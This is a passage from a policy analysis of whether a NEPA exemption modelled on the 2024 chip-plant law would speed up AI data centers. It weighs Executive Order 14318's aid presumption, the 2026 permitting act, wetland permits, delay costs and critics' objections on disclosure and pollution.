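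Order 14318 covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. One way to qualify is for the sponsor to commit at least $500 million. The order directs the Council on Environmental Quality to work with agencies on new categorical exclusions. It also lets officials list qualifying projects on the public FAST-41 dashboard, but being listed does not exempt a project from review.

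In its provision most like the 2024 Act, the order tells agencies to presume that federal aid worth less than 50 percent of a project's cost does not give them enough control to trigger NEPA. As the law firm Williams Mullen explains, this presumption relies on the requirement of substantial federal control, which Congress added to NEPA in 2023. It does not build on the 2024 Act's 10 percent limit for grants. A court could reject the presumption, because an executive order cannot change a statute.

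The order also directs the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support. Without that support, the presumption would have little to apply to. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the administration's data center policy, wants Congress to oversee any such spending.

The White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on the same day as the order. The plan recommends much the same permitting changes, including new exclusions, wider use of FAST-41 and making more federal land available. It also suggests a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, so that developers would not need individual approval to fill small areas of wetland.

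The plan addresses security separately from permits. It would keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). Private developers do not have to meet the higher security standard to get faster permits. This differs greatly from the Institute's proposal, in which security was the reason for giving companies special treatment.

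### What followed the orders

The federal land program outlasted Biden's order. In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centers. The day after Trump signed his order, the department picked four: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers reissued its nationwide wetlands permits and listed data centers among the projects that can use the permit for commercial developments. That permit covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetlands, so it would not help a project like Micron's in New York.

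The Next Web reports that in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted some data center power plants from the Acid Rain Program, which limits power plant pollution under the Clean Air Act. The exemption covers "islanded" plants, which supply a data center without connecting to the grid. Unlike the 2024 Act, which waived only NEPA review, this exemption loosens pollution limits.

Congress also considered a broad exemption, but opponents stopped it. According to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, the Protect American AI Act, a Republican bill, would have excused data centers from key environmental laws. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigned against the bill, says the sponsor sent it to a committee that does not normally handle such laws.

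New exclusions carry some risk for developers because opponents can sue over the rule as well as the project. Beveridge & Diamond's *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* warns that challenges to agencies' new NEPA rules and guidance could cause delays.

### The 2026 permitting act

In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favor (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026), and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

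The act covers many kinds of project, unlike the 2024 Act, so it avoids some of the favoritism that Bruce Westerman objected to in the chip bill. It is meant to speed up energy projects and make new AI data centers cover the electricity costs they add, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). Its permitting changes help renewable energy as well as fossil fuels, and Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called them a major boost for the AI boom. If power is the main barrier, as the Institute argued, faster permits for power projects could matter more to AI companies than an exemption for the data center itself.

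Data centers will have to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, one of the Democratic sponsors, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that they could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately.

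These duties still depend on regulators. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs, and that the law also covers cryptocurrency mines. Fitzgerald's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Kaine and some people in Loudoun County, Virginia, which is among the places with the most data centers, worry that the act will bring more data centers and higher utility bills.

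## What would such an exemption change for a data center?

For most data centers, an exemption modeled on the 2024 Act would change nothing. The Act removed one reason for a NEPA review, the CHIPS award, and a company that builds a data center on private land with its own money usually has no federal award. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI computing clusters in 2026. They advise governments not to subsidize such a lucrative industry. If Washington follows that advice, an exemption tied to subsidies will apply to almost no data centers.

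### What triggers a federal review

No single federal permit covers data centers. State and local governments generally decide where they can go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and the federal approvals vary from project to project. Many of them concern the power supply. These are the main federal decisions that can bring in NEPA:

| Feature of the project | Federal decision | Usually no federal decision if |
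|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Lease, right-of-way or drilling approval | The site and its power lines avoid federal land |
| Federal loan or grant | Award of the money | The company raises its own money |
| Filling wetlands or streams | Section 404 permit | The site has no federally protected waters |
| New gas pipeline | Certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The pipeline stays within one state |
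| Nuclear power | License from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The company buys power from a plant whose license outlasts the contract |
| New transmission line | Right-of-way or Section 404 permit | The line avoids federal land and protected waters |

Two similar projects can therefore need different approvals. In Homer City, Pennsylvania, developers plan 4.5 gigawatts of gas turbines beside a data center, and their connection to the interstate pipeline system needs a federal certificate. Amazon's planned fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio, also need natural gas, but their pipeline stays inside Ohio and falls under state jurisdiction. Microsoft's plan to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island and Fermi America's proposed 11-gigawatt nuclear and gas complex in Texas each depend on a federal license.

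States approve most transmission lines. Congress let federal regulators approve some interstate lines that states won't, but only in areas that the Energy Department designates. By December 2025, the department had not finalized any of these areas.

Air permits are not on the list. A gas plant needs one under the federal Clean Air Act, but a state or local agency usually issues it, and NEPA applies only to federal agencies.

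### One campus, four cases

Suppose Congress applied the 2024 Act's tests for grants and loans to data centers, including a campus that will cost $10 billion to build. (The Act's other test, based on when work started, would depend on the date Congress chose.) The last column applies the presumption in President Trump's Executive Order 14318 that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

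| The campus | Tests copied from the 2024 Act | Presumption in order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| No federal money, land or permit | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt |
| $1.5 billion federal grant | Fails, because 15 percent is over the 10 percent limit | Passes, because 15 percent is under 50 percent |
| $3 billion federal loan | Passes, because loans of any size are exempt | Passes, because 30 percent is under 50 percent |
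| Wetlands to fill, or a site on federal land | Review still applies, unless another exclusion covers it | Review still applies, unless another exclusion covers it |

A typical data center campus has no federal involvement, so NEPA doesn't apply to it even without an exemption. It still needs zoning approval, a power supply and state permits.

The $1.5 billion grant is $500 million over the 2024 Act's limit. Exceeding that limit would not automatically mean a review, because the agency could still decide that it had too little control over the project for NEPA to apply. But agencies have often treated such funding as a trigger for review, according to *Bipartisan SPEED Act Aims to Streamline NEPA Environmental Reviews*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The order allows far larger grants without review. ESA, an environmental consultancy, calculates that under it an $8 billion project could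 receive $3.9 billion in aid without triggering NEPA.

For very large loans, however, the order is stricter than the 2024 Act. A $6 billion loan to the same campus would pass the Act's test but fall outside the order's presumption. A $1 billion grant combined with a $4.5 billion loan might do the same, because the Act excludes loans from its calculation and the order appears to count all federal aid together. The difference matters most for power plants, since the Energy Department supports new kinds of plants through loans.

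Neither the 2024 Act nor the order removes reviews triggered by wetlands or federal land. The Act's savings clause preserves other reasons for review, which is why Micron's chip plant in New York still needed a full impact statement. The order's presumption covers only financial aid. A campus with a federal grant and wetlands on its site might therefore gain very little, because the Army Corps of Engineers would still have to do a review even if the funding agency did not.

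ESA warns that dropping the funding agency could make the process worse. That agency often has a broader view of the project and keeps the other agencies coordinated, while a permitting agency focuses on its own permit. ESA also notes that an award can be exempt from NEPA and still require historic-preservation review. The 2024 Act waived historic-preservation review for exempt chip awards, but the order did not.

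The 2026 permitting act may have changed whether grants and loans trigger review. As introduced, it excluded more actions from the definition of a major federal action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). If the new exclusions cover these grants and loans, a data center could avoid review without passing either test.

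### Why the presumption is weaker than a statute

If Congress exempts grants of up to 10 percent of a project's cost, a judge has little to decide beyond whether a grant is within that limit. The 50 percent figure, by contrast, comes from the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (order 14318), not from a statute. The order relies on a 2023 amendment to NEPA that excludes aid if the agency does not sufficiently control how it is later used. The share of the cost that an agency covers is a poor measure of that control. An agency that pays 15 percent in installments, and can withhold the money if the company misses a milestone, may have more control than one that guarantees a much larger loan and then leaves the company alone.

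A court could therefore decide that a 15 percent grant needed a review after all. Judges have been freer to do so since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that they should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Agencies must apply the order "consistent with applicable law". It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer cannot force a cautious agency to rely on the presumption. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

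The 2026 act makes such a lawsuit less of a threat to a project. Opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). If a judge finds a review inadequate, the agency has to fix it, but the project can continue in the meantime. It is less clear how this rule applies when the agency has done no review, which the presumption would allow.

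### How much review is left to avoid

The Supreme Court had already made NEPA reviews easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval, partly because the federal agency had not sufficiently studied the extra drilling in the basin and the refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent, holding that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a study needs.

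For data centers, this matters most when someone else supplies the power. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will draw on 2.3 gigawatts of new gas turbines that the utility Entergy is building off-site. If a campus like that needed a Section 404 permit, the Corps could probably treat the power plant and the gas wells behind it as separate projects and leave them out of its environmental study. Turbines on the campus would be harder to leave out. An exemption would still free the developer from the remaining study, but that study is now narrower and courts are less likely to reject it.

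Small wetland fills also need less review than they used to. The Corps issues some Section 404 permits individually, after looking at a particular project, and others as nationwide permits that approve a whole type of work in advance, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026). The Corps studies the work's environmental effects when it issues a nationwide permit, so a developer who qualifies does not need a new NEPA study for that fill.

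In January 2026 the Corps added data centers to a permit that already covered commercial buildings, which probably removed doubt more than it created new rights. Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) describes that year's permit changes as modest overall. Similar permits already cover most places where pipelines and power lines cross water.

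If the $10 billion campus filled a third of an acre of wetland, it would be within the half-acre limit for commercial developments and could avoid an individual review without a new law. If it filled five acres, it would need an individual permit, and a law copying the 2024 Act would not exempt that permit from environmental review.

### What a year of delay costs

Delay is expensive enough that even a short review could matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt US data center and estimated that opening three months late would cost $178 million. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or roughly 5.5 percent of the data center's estimated $10 billion lifetime value. That value is a measure of what the business is worth, so it is not comparable with the $10 billion construction cost in the example above.

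A year's delay is expensive because a fully operating center of that size would bring in nearly $200 million a month. The delay costs far less than a year's revenue, though, because much of that income is postponed rather than lost. In the model, even doubling the price of electricity costs less than the delay, at $441 million.

These figures depend heavily on demand for AI. In the same analysis, 5 percent more revenue would raise the data center's value by about 8.5 percent, which is more than it would lose from a year's delay. The conclusions are tentative, since much of the relevant data is private.

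More importantly, the estimate covers delay from any cause and does not show how much of it comes from NEPA. A review delays a project only if the project would otherwise be ready to go ahead. If an environmental assessment takes one year and a grid connection takes three, and both start at once, removing the assessment would reduce paperwork and legal risk somewhat but would not let the data center open any sooner.

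Long waits for power are common. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a grid connection takes about three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take, on average, more than two years to arrive. Companies can often save a year or more by generating their own power, but large gas turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive.

Generating power from gas on site also involves state air regulators. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 but only 184 construction air permits for them, mostly for diesel backup generators. A gas plant that runs all day emits far more than a backup generator and is more likely to need the stricter permits for major sources of pollution.

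A NEPA exemption also would not override local opposition or state efforts to regulate data centers. Edwards reported that data centers were a significant issue in the November 2026 midterms, with residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Heatmap's *How Virginia, Texas, and Other States Are Starting to Regulate Data Centers* describes a Virginia bill that would require site assessments covering noise and distance from homes and schools. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro wants developers to meet standards on power supply and community engagement before they get faster state permits.

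An exemption would therefore help most when a project already has its turbines and state permits and is waiting only for a federal decision. Such projects exist, especially on federal land, where local zoning has less force. Saving a year on one could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the federal decision would usually be a lease or a permit, so Congress would have to exempt that decision directly instead of copying the chip-plant rule, which covers subsidies.

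### The objections

Critics' main complaint is that neighbors would find out too late. The Next Web's *The AI boom needs power and rockets* describes environmental reviews as the way a town learns what a nearby plant will emit. When the White House proposed a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers in July 2025, environmentalists objected that companies could build without first telling the public how they would affect local water, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* later criticized the Army Corps of Engineers for giving data centers a faster route to permits.

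This objection is strong for projects that NEPA would otherwise cover. Data center developers often use non-disclosure agreements, and a Georgia bill to ban such agreements failed in committee in 2026. Without a federal study, residents may have no early source of information about a project. But most private data centers never had a NEPA review, so their neighbors would learn nothing more if the law were kept intact. State disclosure rules could cover many more sites. In 2026, for example, Virginia legislators passed a bill to make data centers publish their water use.

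On-site gas plants raise a more immediate health concern. Residents and activists in South Memphis said that Elon Musk's xAI had run gas turbines there for more than a year without the right permits. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center said the turbines emitted smog-forming pollution and formaldehyde near mostly Black neighborhoods that were already badly polluted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point to the harm to the climate. A gas plant for one Google data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco.

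Supporters of an exemption can correctly say, as they did for chip plants, that other environmental laws still apply. The Memphis dispute partly supports their point, because it was over air permits, which limit pollution, whereas a NEPA study would only have described the pollution. But the argument is weaker for data centers than it was for fabs, because the government is loosening some of those laws. Order 14318 directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up projects by changing rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The agency has also exempted off-grid data center power plants from the Acid Rain Program, and nearly 60 such plants are already running or under construction.

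Another reply is that reviews and lawsuits delay clean power. Resources for the Future, a research group, found that among projects that completed a full impact statement, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects faced a court challenge. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the rest, according to figures cited by Joule Post. Opponents may target projects that would have been slow anyway, so lawsuits may not explain the whole gap. Still, the Breakthrough Institute found that agencies won 71 percent of appeals-court challenges to energy projects, while the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

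Climate advocates disagree about how much the climate would benefit from faster permits. C2ES Action (2026), which campaigns for clean energy, told congressional leaders that the 2026 permitting act would increase investment in clean power and cut the power sector's carbon emissions. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder doubts that the benefit is worth the damage to environmental law. He notes in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the analysis the act's sponsors relied on projects a cut of only about 3 percent in annual power-sector emissions in 2040.

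Even the optimistic estimate is an argument for approving transmission lines, wind farms and solar farms faster. Exempting a data center would not get any of them built. The exemption would save the most time for campuses that supply their own power and don't have to wait for the grid, and those campuses now mostly burn gas.
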